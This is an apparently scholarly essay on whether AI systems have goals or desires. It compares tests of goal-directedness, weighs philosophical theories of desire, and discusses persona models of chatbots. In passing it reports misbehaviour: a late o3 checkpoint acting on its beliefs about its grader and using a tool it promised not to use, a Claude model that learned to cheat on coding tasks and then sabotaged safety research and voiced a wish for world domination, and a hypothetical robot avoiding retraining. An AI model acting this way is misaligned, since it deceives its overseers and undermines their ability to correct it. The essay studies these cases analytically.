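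Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from and how large they can be. A ball in a valley recovers from a change in its position or speed, but not from a barrier across its path or from being turned into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom helps with the barrier, because the robot can lift the ball over it. But the robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, because changing a single bit of its code might stop it working.

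Duality is how clearly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized. The division is clear when a robot moves a vase but not when a tree grows, because no single part of the tree makes the rest grow.

A system is retargetable if a small change to it would make it tend just as reliably towards a different end state. Reversing a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley and overcome the same obstacles on the way. No comparably small change to the ball or the valley would do that. Flint describes the tree as an intermediate case, because growing leaves of a different shape would mean changing the DNA in all of its cells.

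By these standards, a training run resembles the robot more than the ball. It has high duality, because the training program acts on the weights. Flint's example is a short gradient descent program that computes the square root of 2. If someone overwrites its current estimate mid-run, it will still reach the right answer, but damage to the program itself might stop it. The same applies to the weights and the program in training. A training run is also easy to retarget. If an engineer changes the 3 in (*w* − 3)²/2 to a 7, runs from the same starting points will end at 7 just as reliably. In reinforcement learning, changing the sign of the reward trains a policy to avoid what it would otherwise have learned to do. The picture of a ball rolling downhill hides this, because a real valley is much harder to reshape than a loss landscape, which an engineer can change by editing a few characters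 of code.

This result applies to the training program and the weights together. Like the two-lever policy with frozen weights, a trained network does not change if an engineer later edits the loss. So a training run can be highly retargetable even if the network it produces has no target.

A Hopfield network is closer to the tree. Replacing the only pattern stored in a 100-unit network with one that differs in half the units means changing the sign of 2,500 of the 4,950 weights. Changing one weight does not move the end state. In the four-unit network, for example, the stored pattern remains a resting state even if *w*₁₂ changes from 1 to −1.

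Whether the maze policy is retargetable depends on where its target is specified. If the network receives a description of what to look for as an input, changing that description sends the agent somewhere else, but if training has spread a preference for lamps across many weights, redirecting the agent may require more training.

Retargetability is not a sure sign of a goal either. A thermostat can be retargeted by turning its dial, and a steel marble on a tray above several electromagnets would roll to a different place if a different magnet were switched on. The test identifies a small part of the system that determines the end state. This is useful for AI systems, because engineers who can find such a part may be able to change what the system does.

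The table brings the results together. A dagger (†) marks an application that does not come from the test's proponents or from Bedau.

| Test | Marble in a bowl | Training run | Hopfield network | Maze policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a detour that first leads away from the end state | No | No† | No† | Yes† |
| At least two independent variables | No, in the ideal case | Yes† | Yes† | Yes: positions of agent and lamp† |
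| Persistence | About 0.02, or 1 in syrup† | 1 with a step size of 0.5† | 1 inside the basin of attraction† | 0.5 or 1, depending on how we measure distance† |
| Plasticity | About 0.05, or 1 in syrup† | 1 with a step size of 0.5† | 1 inside the basin of attraction† | 0.5 if routes are twice the direct distance† |
| Robustness | Recovers from changes in position and speed | Recovers from changes to the weights† | Recovers from a few wrong units† | Recovers from a moved agent, a moved lamp or a closed corridor† |
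| Duality | Unclear† | High: program and weights† | Low: the units act on one another† | High: network and surroundings† |
| A small change redirects it | No | Yes, in the code for the loss or reward† | No† | Yes, if the target is an input† |

Only the row on detours separates the policy from all three of the other systems.

### Conversations that end in the same place

A policy can also reach the same end state repeatedly without pursuing it. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and risks, Anthropic described long conversations between two copies of Claude and named one outcome the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Ko and Geiping (2026) summarize the finding in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, writing that the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words in more than 90 per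 cent of the conversations.

Other models do this too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort conversations into six phases, the last two of which correspond to spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached those phases in the first half of a conversation and stayed there, although some conversations never reached them.

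Ko and Geiping studied a more ordinary setting, in which two models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted every reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for each topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began in a region shared with other models and moved towards one of its own. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, and so did conversations where neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, but not equally. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence.

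The repeated runs are the best evidence that these end states are real. Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above 1 for every model, but this adds no evidence because their formula always gives a score above 1. The formula divides the average squared distance between two models' end states by the spread of one model's own end states, so two models with the same end states and the same spread would score about 2.

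The conversations look goal-directed by Nagel's two signs, since they end in similar places from different starting topics and roles. A feedback loop would produce the same pattern. Jake Eaton, who interviewed two Anthropic researchers for *Claude Finds God*, described the bliss state as such a loop. One explanation Ko and Geiping mention is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies.

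Suppose we could rate the warmth of a message from 0 to 10, and each copy replied 10 per cent more warmly than the message it received. A conversation that started at 1 would reach 10 after 25 replies, and one that started at 3 would get there after 13. If a person inserted a cold message rated 2, the warmth would fall and then climb back. The loop has plasticity and persistence with respect to a warmth of 10, but no copy chooses its reply in order to reach 10.

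An obstacle could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could tell both copies that the conversation will end after ten messages. If the copies were pursuing the bliss state, they should hurry towards it or look for a way to continue. In a simple feedback loop, the warmth would rise at the usual rate and the conversation would end before reaching that state. The copies might also hurry for other reasons, such as a habit of wrapping up conversations politely, so the test would work better with several kinds of obstacle.

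### A formal measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a mathematical measure of goal-directedness. By this measure, a decision is directed at an objective to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimizes that objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains the measure with a mouse that may or may not want some cheese. The score is lowest if the mouse moves at random and highest if it always takes the one best step towards the cheese.

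We can measure this by comparing two predictions of the mouse's moves. In the first, the mouse goes left or right with equal probability. In the second, it wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes, at whatever rate best fits its behaviour. The score is how much better the second prediction is on average, in bits per move. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1, one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28, and one that does so half the time scores 0.

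The formal measure separates a marble in syrup from the maze policy only if the tests include obstacles like James's. On an open slope, the marble always moves towards the bottom, so assuming that it wants to be there predicts every move, and it scores a full bit. Now suppose that in half the trials a card blocks the way and the best first move is backwards. The marble still moves forwards every time, so it makes the best move in only half the trials and scores 0, provided that mistakes count equally in both kinds of trial. The maze policy makes the best move every time and scores 1.

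*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the agent must act optimally and generalize perfectly to those environments. Real policies make mistakes and behave oddly in new situations. The paper instead proposes looking inside the network for representations relevant to the goal.

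### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a particular model of the agent fits its behaviour.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments concern cases where the measure of MacDermott and colleagues breaks down. If the maze contains no cheese, every move is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. The same is true if every path leads into a black hole and the mouse "wants" to reach it. The measure gives a score of 0 when an agent cannot affect the objective, but Rajcic and Søgaard think the result for the black hole depends on how someone sets up the model. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too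 large to carry out. These are limitations of one measure. They don't show that there is no fact about what a mouse wants, since a mouse can want cheese even when there is none in the room.

More generally, behaviour may not show how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. Tugby discusses a similar example, in which a cat crouches in front of a hole and nothing comes out. The cat could be waiting for a mouse or a bird. A natural response is to ask what it would do if either appeared, but Tugby argues that the obvious definitions based on such conditional statements face counterexamples or become empty.

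This argument shows that no finite set of tests can rule out every possible description of a goal. But many descriptions lead to different predictions, and an experimenter can pick some of these and use the agent's behaviour to choose between them. Offering the mouse a yellow block and a piece of white cheese would show whether it follows the colour. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test when they let the CoinRun agent run through the end wall, which showed that it was not simply heading for the wall.

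Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of artificial data points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. They acknowledge that the choice of classifier might be responsible, but they argue that, more fundamentally, networks do not directly encode goals, and many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

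The experiment supports a much narrower conclusion. The networks classified data points, so they had no environment to act in and no obstacles to get around. "Goal" here means only the dataset on which a network was trained. Even a complete failure to recover the dataset would provide little evidence about whether a policy that steers an agent through a maze has a goal.

The failure may also have come from using raw weights. Suppose a simplified cart network multiplies the distance to the lamp by *w*₁ and then by *w*₃. Weights of (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) both move the cart halfway to the lamp, while (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5) both move it the same distance away from the lamp. No linear classifier can separate these two behaviors using *w*₁ and *w*₃ as inputs. The weights do contain the information, because their product is 0.5 when the cart approaches the lamp and −0.5 when it moves away. A non-linear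 classifier could learn to multiply two weights, but with many weights it might need far more than 1,000 examples to find the right combination.

Another possibility is that a network trained on one task could often have solved the other as well. No method could then tell which task it had learned, because its weights would be consistent with both. This would be the same ambiguity as in the network that learned about red doors, and a reason to test networks on new inputs. Two networks that behave differently on those inputs could still differ objectively.

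Bush and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the plans of the Sokoban network, which takes actions. They looked for specific concepts in its activations instead of its raw weights, so their success does not prove that every goal is readable. It does show that the failure with 1,000 classifiers of data points is not evidence of a general limit.

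## Which process an attribution of desire is about

Before anyone can test an AI system for a desire, they have to decide what in the system might have one. People say that a chatbot "wants to minimize its loss", "wants reward" or "only wants to predict the next word". Each remark treats something from training as an object of desire, without making clear whether the training program, the network or both together are supposed to want it. It also matters whether the remark is about the system during training or in use, because a chatbot in use normally has fixed weights.

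### "It wants to minimize its loss"

The training program lowers the loss. If "it" refers to this program, "minimize" fairly describes what the program does, but "wants" adds nothing. On the action-based theory of desire, a program that wanted low loss would take whatever steps it believed would lead there. The training program has no beliefs and only follows the slope, so it can stop in a shallow dip even when a deeper one lies behind a ridge.

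If "it" is the network, the sentence credits the network with something the training program does to it. A network in use doesn't receive its loss as an input and can't change it. For example, the finished OPEN-1B model's loss on a given text stays the same no matter how many questions people ask the model.

A trained network could still want low loss even if it had no way to affect it, just as people want good weather. A capable model with access to its own training code might use that access to lower its loss, and what it did with the code would then be the evidence for the desire. The drop in loss during training is not evidence, because training also lowers the loss of networks that only sort photographs.

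### "It wants reward"

In reinforcement learning the policy's own actions earn the reward, so a desire for reward could at least guide them. That desire could also outlast training, just as someone can keep working for a dead parent's approval. The late o3 checkpoint comes close to this. Its weights were fixed while it worked on the test tasks, yet its choices followed what it believed about the grader. But the CoinRun agent also learned from reward, and it ran past the coin. So "it wants reward" can be true of a policy with fixed weights, but only the policy's behavior can show whether it is.

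People can easily skip that step and infer a system's goal from its reward. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) doubts that chatbots intend to communicate, partly because they are "optimized not to communicate information but to maximize an objective function". That function is a reward model, which rates how suitable a reply is. It is not guaranteed to consistently favour replies that convey a particular fact over replies that don't.

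That is a reasonable point about training, but developers use the reward model to change the weights, and the chatbot ordinarily writes its replies without using it. If the reward model's score doesn't depend on whether a reply conveys a fact, this part of training gives us no reason to expect the chatbot to try to convey it. The chatbot may still have learned to do so elsewhere, for instance from the enormous amount of text whose writers were trying to tell people things.

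### "It only wants to predict the next word"

The word "predict" means different things in training and in use. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, the training program shows the network part of a document. The network gives a probability for each possible next token, and the program compares these probabilities with the token that comes next in the document. In use, there is no existing next token to compare against. The software picks a token according to the network's probabilities and adds it to the text, which would more naturally be called writing.

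A system that wanted its predictions to come true could write text that is easy to predict. Halfway through a recipe, it could write "salt" again and again, and after twenty repetitions the next word would be easy to guess. Pretraining does not encourage this. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) points out that a network's outputs during pretraining do not affect its later inputs, because the next words come from the document whatever the network predicted. The network therefore cannot learn to exploit such an effect. Small language models do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, but a feedback loop in which each repetition makes another more probable is enough to explain that.

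The "only" is also wrong for most chatbots, because developers go on to train them with rewards for whole replies.

The best argument for the sentence is that next-word prediction explains a lot of what language models do. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) recommends a "teleological approach", which starts from the problem a system developed to solve and works out its likely strengths and weaknesses. The paper compares this to research on birds. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds and find them again months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Because language models developed by predicting internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the task or the answer is common in such text, even when its frequency should make no difference.

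They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found the effect they expected. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53 per cent of the time when it was an improbable one. On a simple cipher, it was right 51 per cent of the time for probable answers and 13 per cent for improbable ones. In one example, GPT-4 had to move every letter back 12 places in the alphabet, which is much rarer online than moving it 13 places. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

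Bayes' rule explains this kind of error. The probability of a decoding is proportional to how well it fits the coded message multiplied by how common it is as text. Suppose the right answer has a fit of 0.9, and a wrong answer has a fit of 0.01 because the model has learned the cipher imperfectly. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times as common, it is about 11 times as probable as the right one. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the wrong answer would have a fit of zero, so its probability would be zero however common it was.

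This explanation doesn't require any desire for probable text. A person reading a smudged note also tends to see the more likely word, but they want to know what the note says. Another comparison from McCoy and colleagues illustrates the difference between explaining a behaviour and finding a desire behind it. The human body plan goes back to animals that walked on four legs, which helps explain why people get back pain, but it does not follow that people want to walk on all fours.

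The effect can survive a change of training objective. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, a later OpenAI model. It did much better than its predecessors on rare versions of tasks, but it was still more accurate, and needed less written reasoning, when the answer was probable. GPT-4 and o1 are both old, and current models may make few of these mistakes. The results are still good evidence that a training task can shape a policy's abilities long after developers start training it for something else.

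### The case for the policy

On the action-based theory, beliefs and desires together explain actions. Whatever has the desire must therefore be the thing that acts, and it must have beliefs, or something enough like them to guide its actions.

Of training, settling and the policy, only the policy fits this description, because it responds to a situation by changing it. Training changes the weights by a rule that doesn't depend on what anything believes. Settling ends in a pattern of activations or, in some robots, a plan, and a plan doesn't move anything by itself. Strictly speaking, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions and can't act on its own, so "the policy wants X" is short for "a system running with these weights wants X".

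Even when we know where to look for a desire, we may not find one there. The cart's policy, for example, moves the cart towards the lamp but cannot get it round a block on the track.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a way to test for intent. Roughly, a system intends to bring about an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome already guaranteed. In one trial, a user having a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to seek medical attention. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 suggested taking the aspirin. In another trial, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana" once. It stopped trying when the user had already said "banana", but carried on when the user had said "apple".

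GPT-4's training history was the same throughout, so neither its training loss nor its past rewards can distinguish the banana goal from the medical one. The difference shows only in how the policy responds to its situation. A few examples are weak evidence of intention, because a model that had only learned how sensible conversations go would also stop recommending help that is on its way. Many more trials with unusual outcomes would be more convincing.

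Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also argue for starting with behaviour. Many researchers look inside language models for activity that corresponds to beliefs or desires, but Friedman and Duede consider these methods too fragile to answer the question on their own. Labelling an internal pattern "wants to help" is of little use if we cannot say what the model would do differently without that pattern.

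### How training explains a disposition

Even if the policy is the right subject for an attribution of desire, training still has to explain why the policy behaves as it does. *Explaining Behavior* (1988), by the philosopher Fred Dretske, distinguishes the triggering cause of a behaviour, which makes it happen now, from its structuring cause, which set things up so that this trigger has this effect. This distinction shows how training can explain the policy's behaviour without being what the policy wants.

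When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring. The structuring cause is the electrician's wiring, which explains why pressing the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. The electrician did the work to earn money, but that doesn't make earning money the doorbell's goal.

In the cart, a lamp to the right is the triggering cause of a move to the right. Training is the structuring cause, because it explains why a positive distance moves the cart right and not left. If the engineers used reinforcement learning, the reward is part of that explanation, just as the electrician's fee is part of the explanation of the wiring. The reward helps explain why the cart is the kind that goes right when the lamp is to the right, but not why it went right on a particular occasion.

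Reward can also become something the policy pursues. A child whose parents praise tidiness may grow up to want a tidy room, praise, or both. Praise is a structuring cause in every case, so we can't tell which desire the child has just from knowing about the praise. We could find out by seeing whether the child still tidies when they believe nobody will ever know.

Dretske himself would not have separated learning from desire so sharply. On his account, roughly, a desire for food is an internal state that makes food reinforcing, so getting food strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Other philosophers go further and treat learning as the essence of desire.

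### Theories that tie desire to learning

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend such a theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). In their view, to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. When a thirsty person notices that she has water, this contributes to a signal in her brain that drives a form of learning. Her desire is the link between representing the water and producing that signal, and trying to get water and enjoying it are typical effects of the desire.

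Arpaly and Schroeder's theory handles some cases better than the action-based theory. A fan can want her team to have won a match that finished an hour ago, though she can't affect the result. An action theorist has to say what she would do if she could affect the past, while Arpaly and Schroeder can say that news of a win would act as a reward. Their theory is also based on scientific findings about how brains learn. *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a guide for philosophers of mind, argues more generally that principles from reinforcement learning can improve philosophers' accounts of desire.

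If this is right, training looks much more like the place to find an AI system's desires. But the theory does not support the claim that the system wants reward. The thirsty person wants water, not the learning signal that water produces. Likewise, if a scoring rule gives the cart a reward of 1 whenever it ends up nearer the lamp, the thing treated as a reward is being nearer the lamp, not the number.

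It is also unclear whose desire this would be. In a person, the same perceptions and beliefs guide action and feed the learning signal. In the cart, the network receives a distance and chooses a move, while separate code written by the engineers measures where the cart ended up and issues the reward. The network need not represent what that code measures. The desire would have to belong to a larger system that includes the scoring rule and the training program.

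That system stops existing when training ends. If the engineers freeze the weights, nothing can act as a reward any more, so the desire for the lamp disappears, although the cart still drives to the lamp as before. Arpaly and Schroeder's defenders could accept this and say that the frozen cart runs on habit. That is consistent, but it makes desire a poor guide to what a finished AI system will do. Networks like those that Wang and colleagues trained would be an exception, because they receive rewards as inputs and keep learning through their activations while their weights are fixed. Their learning happens inside the policy, so the policy might be the subject of the desire even on this theory.

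Butlin connects goals to learning in a way that avoids the problem with freezing. He compares AlexNet, an image classifier that learned from correctly labelled pictures, with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. Unlike AlexNet's answers, DQN's actions affected what it saw next, and its training method credited points to the earlier actions that had made them possible.

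Suppose a player can either take 0.2 points immediately or open a door, which earns no points but leads to a room where the next action earns 1 point. The training method keeps an estimate of the value of each action, starting at zero. In this example, it moves an action's estimate halfway towards the points just earned plus 0.9 times the estimate for the best next action. The first visit to the room raises the estimate for the action there to 0.5. On the second trip, the estimate for opening the door therefore rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, which is already more than the 0.2 points available immediately. The network comes to favour the door because it leads to a later reward.

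Butlin holds that a system is an agent with a goal if its outputs come from learning or reasoning that is sensitive to such consequences and promotes reward over a whole episode. This criterion excludes AlexNet and language models that have only learned to predict text. It also generally excludes systems like the two-lever policy, because pulling a lever does not change the situation the policy faces next. But it includes a policy that was trained by this kind of learning and whose weights engineers then froze, because that learning still explains what the policy does.

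In Butlin's sense of "goal", a frozen policy can have the goal of getting more reward even when it appears to be pursuing something else. By this standard, the CoinRun agent fails at its goal when it runs past the coin, although it is very competent at going right, which is what it appears to be pursuing.

The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different questions. Butlin's account supplies a standard of success based on history, much as natural selection supplies one for hearts. A fluttering heart is failing at its function of pumping blood, but a doctor can't predict from that function what the heart will do next. Butlin says that his account is not meant to capture what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way instead of out of habit.

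In one of Butlin's own cases, two networks behave alike but were trained differently. Engineers record how a maze agent behaves in every situation, then train a second network to copy it from the recordings. Both networks take a detour around a closed corridor to reach the lamp. Butlin would say that only the original is an agent, because the copy learned its moves as correct answers rather than for what they lead to. Yet someone who wants to keep either network away from the lamp has to block the same corridors. If we attribute desires in order to anticipate actions, we should treat the two alike.

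### Systems that keep learning

All this assumes a clear division between training and use, which some systems lack. If a company updated a chatbot's weights every night based on people's ratings of that day's conversations, the training program would be part of the system in use. Over several months, the chatbot and training program together might respond to changes in what people rate highly, and it would be tempting to say that the combined system wants good ratings.

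If someone swaps the rewards in the two-lever example and learning continues, the system eventually switches levers, but only after the policy happens to try the one that now gives the reward. Telling the system about the swap would make no difference, because neither the policy nor the training program can use the information. The system as a whole tends towards reward, but it follows a slope, as the marble does. A system that wanted reward would go to the right lever once it believed the reward was there.

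A network that receives its rewards as inputs can switch its behavior after a single failure, and a language model may switch as soon as it reads about the change. This faster learning takes place within the policy, so in these cases the objection no longer counts against attributing desires to the policy.

With nightly updates, an attribution of desire would also need a date. The policy that talks to people on Monday would be slightly different from Friday's, and the two might want different things. This is true of people as well. A job can gradually turn someone who loved teaching into someone who mainly wants promotion, but we attribute the ambition to the person, not to the process that changed them.

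The distinction between the policy and the training program matters most when the policy has information about its own training. In Turner's example, a robot that wants tidy rooms avoids the reward button because pressing it would train the robot to stop tidying. If the robot kept learning in use, the training program would reinforce any button press, while the policy would try to avoid pressing it. Someone who attributed a single desire to the whole system would miss this conflict. A system could conceivably choose and update in a single computation, with no separate policy. The distinction would fail for such a system, and the disagreement between action-based and learning-based theories would matter much more.

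### Training as its developers' tool

The developers certainly have a goal in training. An example from Bedau, whose solution to the equilibrium problem relies on value, helps to show how their goal relates to the process. He imagines people who test how stable a surface is by placing a bowl with a marble in it on the surface and watching the marble. The marble obeys the same physics as before, but its behaviour now benefits someone, so the bowl has a function and belongs to a larger goal-directed system that includes its users.

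In a variation, the marble and bowl are an organ that helps an animal keep its balance. Here too the benefit goes to something other than the marble. Bedau thinks ordinary marbles lack a goal because their return to the bottom need not be good for anyone. A person does not give a marble a goal merely by caring whether it returns to the bottom.

Training, like the bowl on the table, is part of a system with goals, and those goals are the developers'. The developers want a useful model, and they use gradient descent because networks with lower loss tend to be more useful. They choose the loss, stop the run when it has served their purpose, and change the loss if they dislike the result.

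Bedau holds that something is good for a thing only if the thing has interests of its own. Water sustains the vortex in an emptying bathtub, but it isn't good for the vortex the way it is good for a plant. Similarly, a low loss makes the weights likely to stay as they are but doesn't make them better off.

Bedau's account is less helpful for identifying what an AI system itself wants. A robot that delivers parcels benefits its owners and their customers, so it is an instrument, like the training run that produced it, whether or not it also has desires. An agent can also want something that doesn't benefit it, as when a smoker wants a cigarette that is bad for him. Bedau's test explains why the purpose in training belongs to the developers, but we still need to watch how the robot acts to find out what it wants.

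### The policy and the characters it produces

A chatbot raises a further difficulty because the same weights can produce many speakers. A language model writes as a patient assistant when asked for help with a tax form, and as a murderer and then a detective when asked for a play. If the murderer says he wants revenge, few people would attribute that desire to the model. It is less clear whether they should do so when the assistant says it wants to help.

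Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) suggests that the assistant is a character. To predict text well, a network has to learn to simulate the real and fictional people who appear in it. On this view, later training mostly refines one of these characters, the Assistant, without fundamentally changing it. We can discuss the Assistant's goals and beliefs as we discuss Hamlet's, but the AI system is distinct from the character. The idea would help explain why Claude once promised to bring snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

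Its best support comes from an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks. The model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic argues that the training taught the model what sort of character the Assistant is, and that someone who cheats may well be malicious in other ways. When Anthropic explicitly asked for cheating in the training instructions, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. A simple habit of cheating would not explain why the instructions mattered so much.

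Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of how today's assistants behave, but not that it fully explains their behavior. Later training might also give the underlying system goals of its own, separate from any character's, and this seems more likely the longer that training lasts. Similarly, an actor playing Hamlet may want applause, which is separate from Hamlet's desire to avenge his father.

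An experiment could help separate the character from the policy. Researchers could take a model that follows its grader, as the late o3 checkpoint did, and have it do the same tasks while writing as several very different characters, including some who have no reason to care about a grader. We should attribute the tendency to the character if the model followed the grader only when writing as the Assistant, and to the policy if it did so as every character.

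The comparison with Hamlet is limited because an assistant that can run programs may delete real files, while Hamlet's sword kills nobody in the theatre. If a character controls the system's actions, the character's desires matter for predicting what the system will do, whether or not we call them real.

This is close to interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view does not require consciousness or intelligence.

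An interpreter who credits language models with many beliefs may still credit them with few desires. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT several questions about the novelist Balzac's wedding, including where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where he married. Anyone who assumed that the model believed the wedding was in Berdychiv could easily predict its answers. Frankish therefore credits language models with a great many beliefs. But he sees no reason to credit them with wishes to inform or advise anyone, since they have no needs that communicating would meet. He attributes one basic desire to them, to play the "chat game" by producing replies that are cooperative by human standards.

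Frankish also considers whether the model's one desire might be to predict the next word. He rejects this idea because it would be useless for anticipating what a model will write. To get from that desire to the answer about Sally, we would have to attribute to the model detailed beliefs about which words tend to follow which. It is far simpler to assume that the model wants to give a cooperative answer.

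The chat game describes well what a chatbot did with questions about Balzac, but it describes newer systems less well. Frankish credits people with richer desires because what they say is connected to so much else that they do, and models that use tools also do more than talk. If the late o3 checkpoint wanted only to give cooperative replies, we would not expect it to promise not to use a tool and then use it, depending on what it believed about its grader. By Frankish's own standard, we should attribute a further desire if it improves our predictions, and here it does.

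Other philosophers are more cautious. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of what it takes to represent the world. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models could plausibly have the kinds of intentions required for their words to have literal meaning.

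Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets aside whether the desires are genuine and speaks of "quasi-desires", which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as showing desires. He attributes them to the thing we talk to, which in his view is a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or a particular computer. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which can run on several machines around the world and still be one cart.

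On this view, the banana goal existed only within a single conversation. Each test of the late o3 checkpoint involved a new entity with no memory of the others. If one after another of these entities followed the grader, their shared tendency must have come from the weights.
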